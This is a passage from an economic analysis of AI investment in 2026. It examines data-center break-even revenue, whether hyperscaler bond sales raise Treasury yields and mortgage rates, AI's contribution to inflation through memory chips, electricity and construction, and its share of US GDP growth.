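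That comparison probably makes AI look a little too profitable. Some cloud growth has nothing to do with AI. If a third of it would have happened without AI, the AI portion was about $117 billion, slightly below break-even. Google Cloud's sales also include complete AI chip systems that customers buy outright, which bring in money once rather than every month as rented servers do. But the cloud figures exclude the advertising revenue that AI generates. Meta's capex is part of the $775 billion, and its advertising revenue grew by about $52 billion a year, partly because AI helps it choose which ads to show.

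To earn $211 billion more, the four cloud businesses would have to grow by about 43% from their current revenue rate of $486 billion a year. That is less than their latest growth of 56% and close to Amazon's forecast of over 40% for its own cloud in both 2027 and 2028. The 2026 spending could therefore break even if growth slows only moderately. Breaking even on 2027 spending would require additional revenue, and Amazon expects its capex to rise significantly that year, according to Wallstreetcn.

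The cloud companies also need customers who can afford to keep paying. OpenAI and Anthropic buy huge amounts of computing power, and they can pay for some of it with investors' money. Their own sales are a better sign of what people will pay for AI, but adding those sales to cloud revenue would count much of the same money twice. OpenAI's contract with Oracle averages about $60 billion a year. To cover that with half its revenue, OpenAI would need revenue of $120 billion a year, and it also has to pay Microsoft, Amazon and CoreWeave.

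### Could more efficient AI leave data centers idle?

AI developers keep finding ways to do the same work with less computing power. If a new method halves the computing needed for each task, existing servers can handle twice as many tasks. Unless customers double their use, the servers' owners will have to leave some idle or cut prices, while still owing the same interest.

Investors have doubted AI spending before. In January 2025, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of market value in one day after a capable, cheaply trained model from the Chinese company DeepSeek attracted attention. The hyperscalers then increased their chip orders. The increase reflects their own expectations and doesn't prove that customers will spend enough to justify it.

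Amazon's figures give better evidence about customers. Amazon reports that Fortune 500 companies, the largest in the US by revenue, spent nearly seven times as much on Bedrock, its service for running AI models, as they did a year earlier. Bedrock as a whole processed nearly 17 times as many tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. If other customers' spending grew at a similar rate, total spending rose sharply even though the average price per token fell by more than half. So far, lower prices seem to have encouraged enough extra use to make up for the price drop.

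Supply is also still short. Amazon's chief executive told investors in the summer that even $220 billion of capex wouldn't give it enough capacity for the year's demand, according to D'Innocenzio (2026), in *Amazon delivers disappointing 3Q results and offers cautious outlook for holiday period*. Oracle says demand for AI computing is growing faster than supply. These companies have an interest in saying so, but they have signed contracts to support it. The backlog of contracts is $578 billion at Amazon Web Services, $677 billion at Microsoft and $664 billion at Oracle, about $1.9 trillion in total.

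Those contracts are linked because AI companies buy from one another. Between its July and October earnings reports, Amazon signed new cloud agreements with Meta, Oracle and OpenAI. If OpenAI cut back, several of the backlogs could shrink together. A shortage in 2026 is also weak evidence about demand in 2029, when the companies will still need customers for the servers they are buying now and newer chips will do the same work more cheaply.

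For now, the evidence favors sufficient demand, and the largest borrowers could survive if demand fell short. If customers used 20% less than the break-even amount and running costs fell in proportion, the companies would lose about $25 billion a year on the equipment they bought in 2026. If that equipment earned nothing, its depreciation and interest would cost $127 billion a year. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta together earn about $550 billion a year in operating profit, so even then they could pay their lenders, and their shareholders would take most of the loss. However, a slump that deep would also reduce their profits from older data centers.

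Oracle has much less room for error. S&P forecasts that it will spend $90 billion to $95 billion on capex this fiscal year. If Oracle financed that at the 8.47% yield on its bonds, depreciation and interest would come to about $19 billion a year, or roughly 70% of its current operating profit. If it spent that much for two years on data centers that nobody used, it would have an operating loss after interest.

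## Whether AI borrowing raises interest rates for governments and households

Wood argued in September that technology companies now compete with governments for long-term money. If he is right, AI borrowing also raises costs for taxpayers and home buyers. He prefers gold to long-term US government bonds, Free Press Journal reported, so the argument supports his investment advice. The evidence suggests that AI borrowing does raise interest rates, but that the AI bonds sold so far have probably added less than 0.2 percentage points to the ten-year Treasury yield.

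### How company borrowing can raise government yields

A ten-year Treasury yield has two parts. One is the average short-term interest rate investors expect over the next ten years, which depends mostly on the Federal Reserve. The other is the term premium, the extra yield investors want for lending for ten years instead of a few months at a time. If investors expect short-term rates to average 4% and the ten-year yield is 4.85%, the term premium is 0.85 percentage points.

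A large supply of long-term bonds can raise the term premium. Pension funds and insurers want only a limited number, and other investors need a higher yield to take the rest. When Amazon or Alphabet sells $5 billion to $6 billion of 30-year bonds, it draws on the same buyers as the Treasury, according to TwentyFour Asset Management's *How hyperscaler issuance is reshaping the Treasury curve* (2026). Some buyers also sell Treasuries to protect themselves against rising interest rates, which adds to the upward pressure on yields.

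AI investment can also raise the neutral interest rate, which is the short-term rate, after inflation, that neither speeds up nor slows down the economy. Interest rates balance saving against what companies, households and governments want to borrow and invest. If companies want to invest several hundred billion dollars more a year and saving stays the same, the neutral rate rises, and the Fed has to keep its rate higher. This can happen even if companies sell no bonds, because cash that Alphabet spends on servers is no longer available to lend or return to shareholders.

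### Treasury yields in 2026

| Date (2026) | 30-year Treasury yield |
|---|---|
| Start of the year | 4.83% |
| 27 February | 4.63% |
| 17 August | 5.31% |
| 5 October | 5.66% |
| 6 November | 5.26% |
| 13 November | 5.48% |
| 25 November | 5.23% |

The August figure, from 智通财经, was the highest since 2007. The others come from Morningstar's *30-Year Treasury Yield Falls to 5.234%* and *30-Year Treasury Yield Rises to 5.480% This Week* (both 2026), or from the changes they list. 智通财经 reported that by late October some Treasury yields had recently reached their highest since 2002. The 30-year yield was probably one of them. The ten-year yield was 4.85% in late November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *10-Year Treasury Yield Falls to 4.85% as Buyers Chase Duration* (2026).

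These movements don't match the timing of AI bond sales well. Oracle and Alphabet sold $45 billion of dollar bonds in February, yet the 30-year yield ended that month at its low for the year. It rose from about 5.24% in mid-September to its October peak during a two-month lull in large AI bond sales. It fell slightly in the week to 6 November, in the middle of the hyperscalers' busiest stretch of the autumn, but jumped the week after.

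The timing of the bond sales makes it hard to attribute most of the year's swings in yields to the sales themselves. But timing alone can't show whether AI borrowing raises interest rates, because investors who expect many new bonds in November may demand higher yields in September.

### Is AI borrowing almost 70% of the government's?

Michael Cembalest of JPMorgan said in a September podcast that the hyperscalers had sold almost 70% as much long-term debt in 2026 as the Treasury had sold in bonds. The accompanying written note, Cembalest (2026), *Rear Window*, puts the figure at 50%.

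Both figures use ten-year equivalents, which adjust for how sensitive a bond's price is to interest rates (its duration). A rise in yields from 5% to 6% lowers the price of a ten-year bond by about 7% and that of a 30-year bond by about 14%, so $1 billion of 30-year bonds counts as nearly $2 billion of ten-year bonds.

Cembalest counts debt of ten years or more from the five hyperscalers and Nvidia, including debt from project companies whose leases they guarantee. He compares it with the net change in long-term Treasury debt rather than total Treasury sales. Strictly, Treasury "bonds" mature in 20 or 30 years and "notes" in two to ten, but Cembalest doesn't specify whether his Treasury figure includes ten-year notes.

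The share rose from 50% to 70% because the Treasury figure shrank, not because AI debt grew. He said in the podcast that the increase came from adding the project companies, but his note already included them. The note puts AI debt at $310 billion in ten-year equivalents, which at 50% implies about $620 billion for the Treasury. *AI Companies' Debt Now Equals 68% of New Long-Term U.S. Treasury Borrowing* (Tiarsmith, 2026) later put AI debt at $303 billion and the share at 68%, which implies only about $446 billion for the Treasury.

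A broader comparison gives a much lower share. *How AI debt financing impacts duration supply and interest rates*, a February 2026 paper by De Vere, Ramaswamy and Searls, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, estimated that AI companies could add $360 billion of ten-year equivalents during the year, about an eighth of what the Treasury would supply. That implies a Treasury total of about $2.9 trillion a year, or $1.9 trillion in eight months.

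| Comparison for January to August 2026 | AI debt | Treasury debt | AI debt as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term debt, net, later figures | $303 billion | about $446 billion | 68% |
| Long-term debt, net, written note | $310 billion | about $620 billion | 50% |
| All Treasury notes and bonds, gross | $310 billion | about $1.9 trillion | 16% |
| Federal deficit, no adjustment for duration | $320 billion | about $1.3 trillion | 25% |
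| Federal deficit, hyperscalers' net dollar bonds only | nearly $120 billion | about $1.3 trillion | 9% |

The deficit rows use eight months' worth of the $1.9 trillion annual deficit. The $120 billion figure comes from PIMCO's *The AI Split Between US Dollar and Euro Investment Grade* (2026). According to Traders Union's *AI debt boom lifts long-term U.S. Treasury yields*, Ramaswamy has since raised his estimate to roughly 15%, close to the 16% in the table.

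The 16% figure is probably a little low as a measure of pressure on investors, because some of the Treasury's new sales only make up for the interest-rate risk that older Treasuries lose as they get closer to repayment. But the 70% figure is misleading as a general description, because it leaves out most of the notes the government sells, even though investors switch between ten-year notes and longer bonds.

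### How many basis points?

Economists have studied how bond supply affects yields mainly through the Fed's bond purchases after the 2008 financial crisis. In 2014 John Williams, then president of the San Francisco Fed, reviewed that research and concluded that $600 billion of purchases lowered the ten-year yield by about 15 to 25 basis points. AI bond sales should raise yields because they add bonds to the market, whereas the Fed's purchases removed them.

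Cembalest's $310 billion covers bond sales through August. Adding the autumn sales brings the total to roughly $400 billion, if they had a similar mix of maturities. That is two thirds of the $600 billion the Fed bought, so it would raise the ten-year yield by 10 to 17 basis points. But the US economy is now about twice as large in dollar terms as it was then, so the same amount of bonds should have about half the effect, or 5 to 8 basis points.

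Investors may also demand higher yields now because they expect more borrowing. Goldman's forecasts of 2027 borrowing by hyperscalers and data center projects add up to about $740 billion. If yields already reflected all of it, the total effect would be 14 to 48 basis points. The top of that range is unlikely because investors knew before 2026 that some of this borrowing was coming, and the companies sell many of their bonds in other currencies.

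The Treasury's attempt to lower long-term yields also suggests a small effect. On 19 August it announced that it would buy back at least $11 billion a month of Treasuries due in ten to 30 years, up from $5 billion, and pay for them with shorter-term debt or its cash balance. By 1 September the ten-year yield was slightly higher than before the announcement. The extra $6 billion a month was small compared with the nearly $39 billion of ten-year equivalents that AI companies were adding.

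### Are investors giving up Treasuries for AI bonds?

In *Hyperscaler issuance tests long-end UST demand* (2026), the bank BNY, which holds securities for large investors, found some signs that AI borrowing raises interest rates for the US government. Banks cut their Treasury holdings by 12% in 2026 and raised their holdings of investment-grade corporate bonds by 9%. Since April, the government has paid slightly higher interest rates at its 30-year bond auctions than traders expected just beforehand.

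BNY called the effect modest, and its figures support that. Bids at long-term Treasury auctions fell a little relative to the amount on offer but stayed within their historical range. Investment managers raised their Treasury holdings by more than half. Pension funds and endowments cut theirs, but they were the only group that didn't add corporate bonds, so they evidently weren't replacing Treasuries with corporate bonds.

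AI bonds put more pressure on long-term rates than the same amount of bank bonds. Banks prefer to pay floating interest rates, so when they sell a fixed-rate bond they usually sign a swap that offsets the interest-rate risk the bond adds to the market. AI companies keep the fixed rate. Some also take out floating-rate private loans and use swaps to fix the rate, which adds more long-term risk for investors to absorb. Ramaswamy estimated this added risk at about $50 billion of ten-year equivalents in the last quarter of 2025, BNN Bloomberg (2026) reported, and Cembalest's count of bonds doesn't include it.

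Other companies have offset part of the increase by selling fewer long bonds. Lotfi Karoui, a credit strategist at Pimco, calculated that 30-year bonds made up less than 10% of US investment-grade sales outside the hyperscalers, the lowest share in several years. AI bonds have also become less like Treasuries as their spreads have widened. MSCI's *The Limits of AI Debt as a Driver of Treasury Yields* (2026) argues that they therefore compete less directly with Treasuries, since an investor who wants something nearly as safe is less likely to choose them.

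### Oil, deficits and the Fed

The 30-year yield hit its low for the year on the last business day before the war with Iran began. The war pushed up oil prices, and investors came to expect higher interest rates from the Fed. The ten-year yield rose 51 basis points between that day and late May. In *AI Financing Needs Do Not Override Cyclical Drivers of Yield*, Karoui attributed 38 points of the rise to expected short-term rates and 13 to the term premium. Even if AI bonds had caused the whole increase in the term premium, they would explain only about a quarter of the rise in the yield.

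Pimco bought about $18 billion of the bonds for Meta's Hyperion campus, so it has a reason to play down the side effects of AI debt. The split comes from a statistical model, and other models would divide the rise differently. More importantly, if AI investment has raised the neutral rate, the effect would appear in expected short-term rates, not in the term premium. Karoui's figures also end before the summer, when yields rose further.

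The longest-term yields seem to have risen because investors want a higher return after inflation, not because they expect more inflation. Gundlach pointed out in September that yields on ordinary 30-year Treasuries and on inflation-protected ones had moved together since late 2021, 董 reported. If investors had come to expect much more inflation over 30 years, the gap would have widened. By August the return after inflation on 30-year Treasuries was close to 3%, about an 18-year high.

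Large deficits could cause higher interest rates as easily as AI borrowing could. The federal deficit is $1.9 trillion a year, which is about 6% of GDP and nearly five times the AI companies' borrowing. TwentyFour considers deficits, stubborn inflation and the loss of Japanese buyers bigger causes than AI debt. Japanese investors can now earn attractive yields at home, where the 30-year government bond yielded 3.97% in September after years near zero.

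But the deficit was already large in 2025, so something else that changed may better explain the rise in yields. AI borrowing looks more important in this respect, because hyperscalers and data center developers worldwide increased their bond sales in 2026 by twice as much as governments did, according to 智通财经. Still, investors may have become more worried about deficits even though they had hardly grown, especially as total federal debt passed $40 trillion.

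Gundlach's own model leaves little of the ten-year Treasury yield for a separate AI effect to explain. It predicts the yield from Germany's ten-year yield and the seven-year average growth of US GDP, not adjusted for inflation. In September it predicted 4.71%, and the actual yield was 4.78%. AI investment could have raised German yields too, but probably not mainly through bond sales, because US technology companies account for slightly more than 1% of the main euro corporate bond indexes (European Central Bank, 2026).

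### Has AI raised the neutral rate?

Johanna Chua, who heads emerging-market economics at Citi, said in October that central banks were starting to recognize that AI had caused a lasting increase in the world's demand for capital, and that this increase was pushing up the neutral rate. The investment firm BlackRock describes the competition for capital as "capital scarcity". According to Pound Sterling Live, Goldman's trading desk wrote that "rates are increasingly a supply problem", citing government deficits and AI spending.

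Research on government deficits allows a rough estimate of how much AI investment could raise interest rates. In 2009 the Fed economist Thomas Laubach estimated that an expected, lasting increase in the deficit equal to 1% of GDP raises long-term interest rates by roughly 20 to 30 basis points. The five hyperscalers' capex rose by about $327 billion in 2026, or about 1% of GDP. If that investment uses up savings the way a deficit does, it could have a similar effect.

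That figure is probably too high for now. Laubach's estimate applies to deficits that investors expect to continue for years, and Brill and others expect AI capex to grow more slowly by the end of the decade. The estimate also overlaps with the effect of bond supply, so the two can't simply be added. Still, the neutral rate may be the more important channel. A pause in bond sales would ease pressure on the term premium, but the neutral rate would stay high as long as companies kept investing at this pace.

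Chua's view is plausible but hard to test in 2026. Economists can't observe the neutral rate directly, so they infer it from how the economy responds to actual interest rates, which takes years.

### Mortgages and federal interest costs

US mortgage lenders base their rates largely on the ten-year Treasury yield. A household that borrows $400,000 for 30 years at 7% pays $2,661 a month. If AI borrowing added 10 basis points to that rate, the payment would rise by $27 a month, to $2,688. An increase of 40 basis points, near the top of the range that includes expected borrowing, would add about $108 a month. Households that already have fixed-rate mortgages would pay nothing extra unless they moved or refinanced.

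Higher yields also raise the federal government's interest costs slowly, because it pays the new rate only on new debt. It sold $540 billion of ten-year notes in the past year, according to BNN Bloomberg, and an extra 10 basis points on those costs $540 million a year. If yields of every maturity stayed 10 basis points higher until the government had replaced all $40 trillion of its debt, the extra cost would reach $40 billion a year, about 2% of the current deficit. Some of that interest would go to the government's own funds, such as Social Security.

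## Christopher Wood's warning that AI spending adds to inflation

Wood warned in September that the AI boom raises both interest rates, which hurts borrowers, and prices, which hurts everyone. He is probably right that AI spending adds to inflation, but the effect looks small, at perhaps 0.1 to 0.4 percentage points of a 3.7% inflation rate. Oil contributes far more.

### Costs now, savings later

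Wood argues that AI spending raises prices because companies have to buy chips, electricity and construction work before their data centers can serve any customers. In the meantime, they compete with other buyers for those resources without adding to the supply of things people want to buy.

AI may eventually lower prices if it raises productivity, the amount workers produce per hour, and so cuts companies' costs. According to Free Press Journal, Wood wrote that large productivity gains could also reduce demand for workers and hold down wages. That would push prices down too, but he expects it to happen only gradually.

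But the two phases overlap. Data centers finished in 2024 and 2025 already serve customers while builders put up new ones, so the effect on inflation in any year depends on both the extra demand from construction and the savings from the AI already running.

AI spending has to keep growing to keep adding to inflation. If companies spent $775 billion on capex in both 2026 and 2027, the spending would keep some prices high but would do little to push them higher. Analysts expect a large increase in 2027, so the pressure on prices will probably continue for at least another year.

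### Why Wood prefers gold to long-term Treasuries

Wood favors gold over long-term US government bonds because he wants protection against a weaker currency. Inflation reduces the real value of the bonds' fixed payments, while the price of gold can rise as the dollar loses purchasing power.

But gold pays no interest. A 30-year Treasury bought in late November yields 5.23%, so gold would have to rise by about that much each year to match it, or roughly 66% over ten years. Wood, who prefers gold, is therefore assuming that inflation will be higher than bond investors expect, or that they will demand much higher yields.

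Investors worried only about inflation could buy inflation-protected Treasuries, whose payments rise with consumer prices. Gundlach advised against long-term ones, 董 reported, because their prices have fallen along with those of ordinary Treasuries. That is a problem for investors who may need to sell early, but those who hold the bonds for the full 30 years still get the protection.

Wood gave a different reason to own gold in a note on 5 November. He argued that an AI slowdown could weaken the economy and lead investors to expect lower interest rates, which would help gold, according to EconoTimes' *Gold Could Gain if AI Spending Slows, Jefferies Strategist Says* (2026). Lower rates would also help Treasuries, so only his inflation argument is a reason to prefer gold to Treasuries.

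### When borrowed money adds to demand

Borrowing matters to Wood's argument because it lets companies spend more than they earn. Whether that raises prices overall depends on where the lenders get the money and whether anyone else spends less.

Suppose a small economy can produce $100 billion of goods and services a year, and people and companies already buy all of them. A technology company then sells $1 billion of bonds to build a data center.

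In the first case, an insurer buys the bonds with money it would otherwise have lent to a homebuilder. The homebuilder cancels $1 billion of houses, and its electricians go to work on the data center. Some prices may change, but total spending stays at $100 billion.

In the second case, a bank buys the bonds. It pays by adding $1 billion to the technology company's account, which creates new money. The homebuilder still gets its loan, so buyers try to spend $101 billion on $100 billion of output.

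| Case | Total spending | Possible output | Rise in average prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| The homebuilder loses its loan | $100 billion | $100 billion | none |
| The bank creates money, and everyone is already busy | $101 billion | $100 billion | 1% |
| The bank creates money, and some workers and factories are idle | $101 billion | $100.6 billion | 0.4% |

Imports reduce the effect. If the company spends $650 million of its $1 billion on servers made in Taiwan, only $350 million goes to local workers and suppliers, and prices in the second case rise by about 0.35%.

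The economy in 2026 was somewhere between these cases. Banks bought more corporate bonds, as BNY found, but they cut their Treasury holdings, so other investors had to lend to the government instead. That looks more like reshuffling existing loans than creating a large amount of new money.

Companies can also add to demand without borrowing. Alphabet, for example, stopped buying back shares and spent the money on equipment and labor for data centers. Shareholders would have reinvested most of that money instead of spending it. The $223 billion of bonds is therefore a poor measure of inflationary pressure. Growth in capex is a better one because it includes spending from the companies' own cash.

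### Most of the rise in inflation came from oil

US inflation is usually measured by the consumer price index (CPI), which tracks the prices of things households buy, weighted by their share of household spending. Prices rose 3.0% in the year to September 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Price Index* (2025), and 2.7% in the year to December. Inflation jumped to 4.2% in May 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported, after war with Iran pushed up oil prices. It eased to 3.4% in August and rose to 3.7% in September, according to CBS News' *September CPI report shows inflation accelerated to 3.7% as energy costs soared*.

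This rough breakdown uses the September figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The last column shows each price change multiplied by the group's share of spending a year earlier.

| | Price change, year to September 2026 | Percentage points of inflation |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | 20.4% | 1.3 |
| Food | 2.5% | 0.3 |
| Everything else | 2.6% | 2.1 |
| All items | 3.7% | 3.7 |

Gasoline alone rose 37.4% in the year to October, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Price Index* (2026), and added about 1.1 points to inflation. Data centers use very little oil, so AI can't explain that increase. Gundlach pointed out in September that a barrel of Brent crude cost almost $100 and that the US government's emergency oil reserve was down to 287 million barrels, less than half its peak.

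Core inflation, which excludes food and energy, is more useful for testing Wood's claim. It fell from 3.0% in September 2025 to 2.6% a year later. If AI spending were a powerful source of inflation, core inflation would probably not have fallen during the fastest increase in that spending so far.

Tariffs complicate the comparison. They raised the prices of many imported goods in 2025, and Alberto Cavallo, an economist at Harvard Business School, estimated with colleagues that they had added about 0.7 points to the CPI by that autumn. A tariff raises prices once, so its effect on the inflation rate fades after a year. That fading could have hidden some new pressure from AI. But goods other than food and energy rose only 0.6% between March and October 2026, so a large effect from either is unlikely.

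In an interview with Kitco News, Kristina Hooper, chief market strategist at the investment firm Man Group, listed several other causes of inflation, including the war in Ukraine and immigration policy. Fewer immigrants could mean fewer construction workers, which would raise builders' wages even if no data centers were built.

### Memory chips and consumer electronics

Memory chips are the clearest case of AI raising consumer prices. AI servers need large amounts of fast memory, and the three big makers, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, have shifted production toward it. That leaves less ordinary memory for laptops and phones, and its contract price more than doubled during 2025. In December 2025 Micron announced it would stop selling memory to consumers under its Crucial brand so it could supply bigger customers, mainly in AI.

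Memory is only part of a device's cost. If a $1,000 laptop contains $120 of memory and storage and the price of those parts doubles, the laptop's price rises 12% to $1,120, assuming the manufacturer passes on the whole increase.

Consumer prices show signs of this. Computer prices rose 0.5% in October 2026, after larger increases in each of the previous three months, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Table 6. Consumer Price Index for All Urban Consumers (CPI-U)* (2026). Smartphone prices rose 1.4%, the largest monthly increase since the Bureau began tracking them separately, and television prices rose 3.3%. The index for electronics normally falls because the Bureau adjusts for quality, so a phone that costs the same as last year's but has a better camera counts as cheaper.

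However, households spend little on these products. Computers make up 0.322% of the index, phones and similar devices 0.400%, and televisions 0.107%, for a total of 0.83%. If AI has raised all their prices by 5% to 15%, it has added 0.04 to 0.12 percentage points to inflation. This estimate assumes that AI caused nearly all of the chip shortage, which seems reasonable for memory but less so for televisions.

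### Electricity bills

Electricity matters more, at 2.5% of the index. Electricity prices rose 2.7% between March and October 2026, an annual rate of 4.7%, while consumer prices as a whole rose 2.2%.

Electricity was getting more expensive long before the AI boom. Gundlach noted that the household price had risen from 12.5 to 18 cents per kilowatt-hour in about eight years. This 44% increase works out to about 4.7% a year, the same pace as in 2026. Utilities were already spending heavily to replace old power lines and protect them from storms and wildfires, and natural gas prices rose sharply in 2022.

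The best evidence that data centers raise electricity costs comes from PJM, which runs the power grid for all or part of 13 mostly eastern states. PJM pays power plants in advance to be available when demand peaks. Its independent market monitor calculated that data centers accounted for $9.3 billion, or 63%, of the cost of those payments for the year to May 2026. Utilities pass these costs on to households, including many far from any data center.

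Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consulting firm Brattle found, however, that between 2019 and 2024 electricity prices rose less in the states where electricity use grew fastest. A grid has large fixed costs, and new customers help pay for them as long as there is spare capacity. The PJM evidence is more relevant to 2026 because the region has little spare capacity left.

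Data centers could therefore plausibly cause between a quarter and a half of the current national increase. That would add 0.03 to 0.06 points to inflation through household bills. Businesses spend about as much on electricity as households do, so they could add a similar amount by charging customers more.

### Power equipment and construction wages

Consumers don't buy power equipment directly, so it has no weight of its own in the index and affects them mainly through electricity bills. The energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie estimated in 2025 that a large power transformer cost 77% more than in 2019. Much of that increase came from expensive steel and copper and from demand to replace old equipment, before AI companies were buying on today's scale.

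Utilities also recover the cost over decades. If they paid an extra $10 billion for equipment, they might charge customers about $1 billion a year for it. Households would pay about half of that, or 0.2% of their combined bills of around $270 billion. This would add about 0.005 percentage points to the CPI, which the electricity estimate above already includes.

Construction wages also affect consumer prices indirectly. Construction workers' hourly pay rose by roughly 4% in 2025, only slightly faster than pay in other industries. Electricians on data center sites can earn much more than the average, but they are a small part of a workforce that also builds houses, roads and shops.

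Construction wages make up around 3% of the cost of everything the economy produces. If data centers raised those wages by 1% to 3% and builders passed on the full increase, overall prices would eventually rise by 0.03% to 0.09%. Only part of that would reach consumer prices in the first year, because the CPI measures housing costs by rents, and new buildings are a small share of all homes. Assuming a third does, it would add 0.01 to 0.03 percentage points to inflation that year.

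### Adding up the effects

| | Weight in the CPI | Price increase assumed to come from AI | Points added to inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers, phones and televisions | 0.83% | 5% to 15% | 0.04 to 0.12 |
| Household electricity | 2.5% | 1.2% to 2.4% | 0.03 to 0.06 |
| Electricity used by businesses | none directly | 1.2% to 2.4% | 0.03 to 0.06 |
| Power equipment | none directly | included in electricity | included in electricity |
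| Construction wages | none directly | 1% to 3% | 0.01 to 0.03 |
| Total | | | 0.11 to 0.27 |

These estimates are rough because the Bureau doesn't record why prices change, but the weights limit the possible error. Electricity and the three kinds of electronics together contributed 0.03 points to October's 0.4% rise in prices, even though electricity had its largest increase since April. Housing costs contributed more than three times as much. If AI caused the entire 0.03 points, it would account for only about 8% of the month's inflation.

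The table leaves out the effect of AI spending on overall demand. For example, an electrician who earns more at a data center also spends more at restaurants. The five hyperscalers' capex grew by about 1% of GDP in 2026, but much of the equipment came from abroad and some of the data centers are in other countries. If half of the increase went to US goods and labor, it added 0.5% of GDP to demand. In economists' models, an extra 1% of GDP in demand commonly raises inflation by 0.1 to 0.3 points when the economy has little spare capacity. On that basis, the effect through overall demand is 0.05 to 0.15 points, some of which the table already counts under wages.

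The full range is then about 0.1 to 0.4 points, and even the top is only about a third of what gasoline added. Wood's claim is strongest for particular markets such as memory chips, where AI companies buy a large share of the supply.

### What the Federal Reserve decided

The Fed raised its main interest rate by a quarter of a percentage point in September 2026, to a range of 3.75% to 4%, and kept it there on 28 October. Two of the 12 voting officials, Lisa Cook and Beth Hammack, wanted another quarter-point increase in October (Gioino, 2026, *For the first time since 1992, a Fed governor and president dissented*). Just before the October decision, traders saw a 78% chance of an increase in December. *Fed leaves rates steady as governor Lisa Cook dissents* (Irwin, 2026) also reported that officials had signaled they might raise rates again by the end of the year.

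In his opening statement to reporters on 28 October, Kevin Warsh, who became Fed chair in May, named higher energy prices as a cause of inflation but not AI (Warsh, 2026, *Transcript of Chairman Warsh's Press Conference Opening Statement*). He also said that capital spending was a historically high share of GDP, that high-tech investment was growing fastest, and that these trends "bear watching".

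Warsh described the Fed's task as keeping price increases in some sectors from spreading across the economy. This applies to price increases caused by AI as well as by oil. If laptops become more expensive and households buy fewer of other things, average prices may hardly change. A shortage of chips causes lasting inflation only if wages and prices in other industries rise in response.

The October figures, published two weeks later, gave the Fed some reason to worry about that. Core prices rose 0.3% that month, above the 0.2% analysts had forecast (Cameron, 2026, *Inflation report finds prices rose faster than expected before midterms*). PBS News' *Inflation runs hotter than expected as higher prices extend beyond the gas* (2026) reported that price increases had spread beyond gasoline. Food, furniture and public transportation all became more expensive, and none depends much on chips or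 data centers.

Raising rates is also an inefficient way to slow AI spending, because home buyers and small businesses are much more sensitive to borrowing costs than the hyperscalers. If the Fed raises rates to offset demand from AI, it does so mostly by reducing other borrowers' spending, as with the homebuilder in the first example. AI spending would then add little to inflation, but those other borrowers would be worse off.

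### Could AI lower prices instead?

Warsh argued in the *Wall Street Journal* in November 2025, before he became chair, that AI would significantly reduce inflation by raising productivity.

AI could lower inflation by reducing the labor cost of each product. If pay rises 4% in a year and workers produce 2% more per hour, that cost rises by about 2%. If AI helps them produce 3% more, it rises by only 1%. Labor is more than half of business costs, so if companies passed on the saving, inflation would be at least half a percentage point lower. To cancel out the 0.1 to 0.4 points that building data centers adds to inflation, AI would need to raise yearly productivity growth by roughly 0.2 to 0.7 points.

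In October, Warsh called productivity growth strong. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November that output per hour at nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher in the third quarter than a year earlier. That is above the 1.5% average from 2007 to 2019, but at the low end of the range for the past two years. If AI were already lowering costs across the economy, productivity growth should be speeding up as more companies adopt it.

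Forecasts of AI's effect on productivity vary widely. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), MIT economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity, a related measure, by no more than 0.66% over ten years, or less than 0.07 points a year. That is far too little to offset the cost of the build-out. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, also writing in 2024, used a similar method with different assumptions and got a median of about 0.7 points a year, which would be enough. AI can now do many tasks it couldn't in 2024, so Acemoglu's estimate in particular is probably too low.

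*The impact of artificial intelligence on output and inflation* (Aldasoro, Doerr, Gambacorta and Rees, 2024) models how AI's initial effect on inflation depends on whether people anticipate its benefits. In the model, if the benefits surprise people, inflation falls at first because companies can produce more before anyone spends more. If households and companies expect to be richer, they spend and invest more before the extra output arrives, and inflation rises right away.

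The second version looks more like 2026. Companies are investing hundreds of billions of dollars because they expect AI to pay off, and investors have bid up technology shares for the same reason. The model therefore supports Wood's warning for the near term without ruling out lower inflation later.

### What would show who is right

The effect of AI on inflation would be easier to see if oil prices fell or stopped rising for a long period. If gasoline stayed at its October price for a year, the 1.1 points it adds to the inflation rate would disappear. With food and core prices rising as they did in September, inflation would then be about 2.6%. Wood's case would look stronger if core inflation instead rose above 3%, led by electronics, electricity and building costs, while tariffs stayed the same.

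Comparing regions would help separate data centers from other causes of higher electricity prices. Virginia has more data centers than any other state. If bills there rose much faster than in places with similar fuel and grid costs but few data centers, AI would be the most likely explanation. If electronics prices fall again once memory makers open new factories, the chip shortage will have caused a temporary rise in prices.

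If the productivity argument is right, labor costs per unit of output should grow more slowly even as wages keep rising. A few good quarters wouldn't be enough evidence, because productivity figures are volatile and the government often revises them. Productivity should also grow faster in industries that use AI heavily than in those that don't. If it grew just as fast in both, something other than AI would probably be responsible.

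The next inflation report is due on 10 December, a day after the Fed finishes its last meeting of the year. It should include the 12-month rate again, which the Bureau couldn't calculate for October because a government shutdown had stopped it from collecting prices a year earlier.

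## The estimate that AI investment supplied nearly half of US economic growth

Wood also argued that the US economy has come to depend on AI spending. He estimated that AI investment accounted for nearly 48% of real GDP growth in the year to the second quarter of 2026, Free Press Journal reported. Official data show a similar share only if AI investment is defined broadly and imports are not subtracted. With imported equipment subtracted, AI investment supplied roughly a fifth of growth.

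Wood's estimate covers the second quarter of 2025 to the second quarter of 2026, so it matches neither calendar year 2026 nor the eight months in which the companies sold $223 billion of bonds.

The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), the government agency that measures GDP, reports each quarter's growth at an annual rate, the amount the economy would grow in a year at that pace. When Wood wrote, BEA's figures were 4.4% for the third quarter of 2025 (BEA, *Gross Domestic Product, 3rd Quarter 2025 (Updated Estimate), GDP by Industry*, 2026), 0.5% and 2.1% for the next two quarters (BEA, 2026), and 1.5% for the second quarter of 2026 (BEA, *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 2nd Quarter 2026*, 2026). These rates average 2.1%, so the economy was about 2.1% larger than a year earlier. By Wood's 48% estimate, AI investment therefore added about one percentage point to growth.

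### How economists calculate a contribution to growth

GDP is the sum of consumer spending, investment, government spending and exports, minus imports. The contribution of any part depends on its size and how fast it grows:

contribution to growth ≈ share of GDP × growth rate

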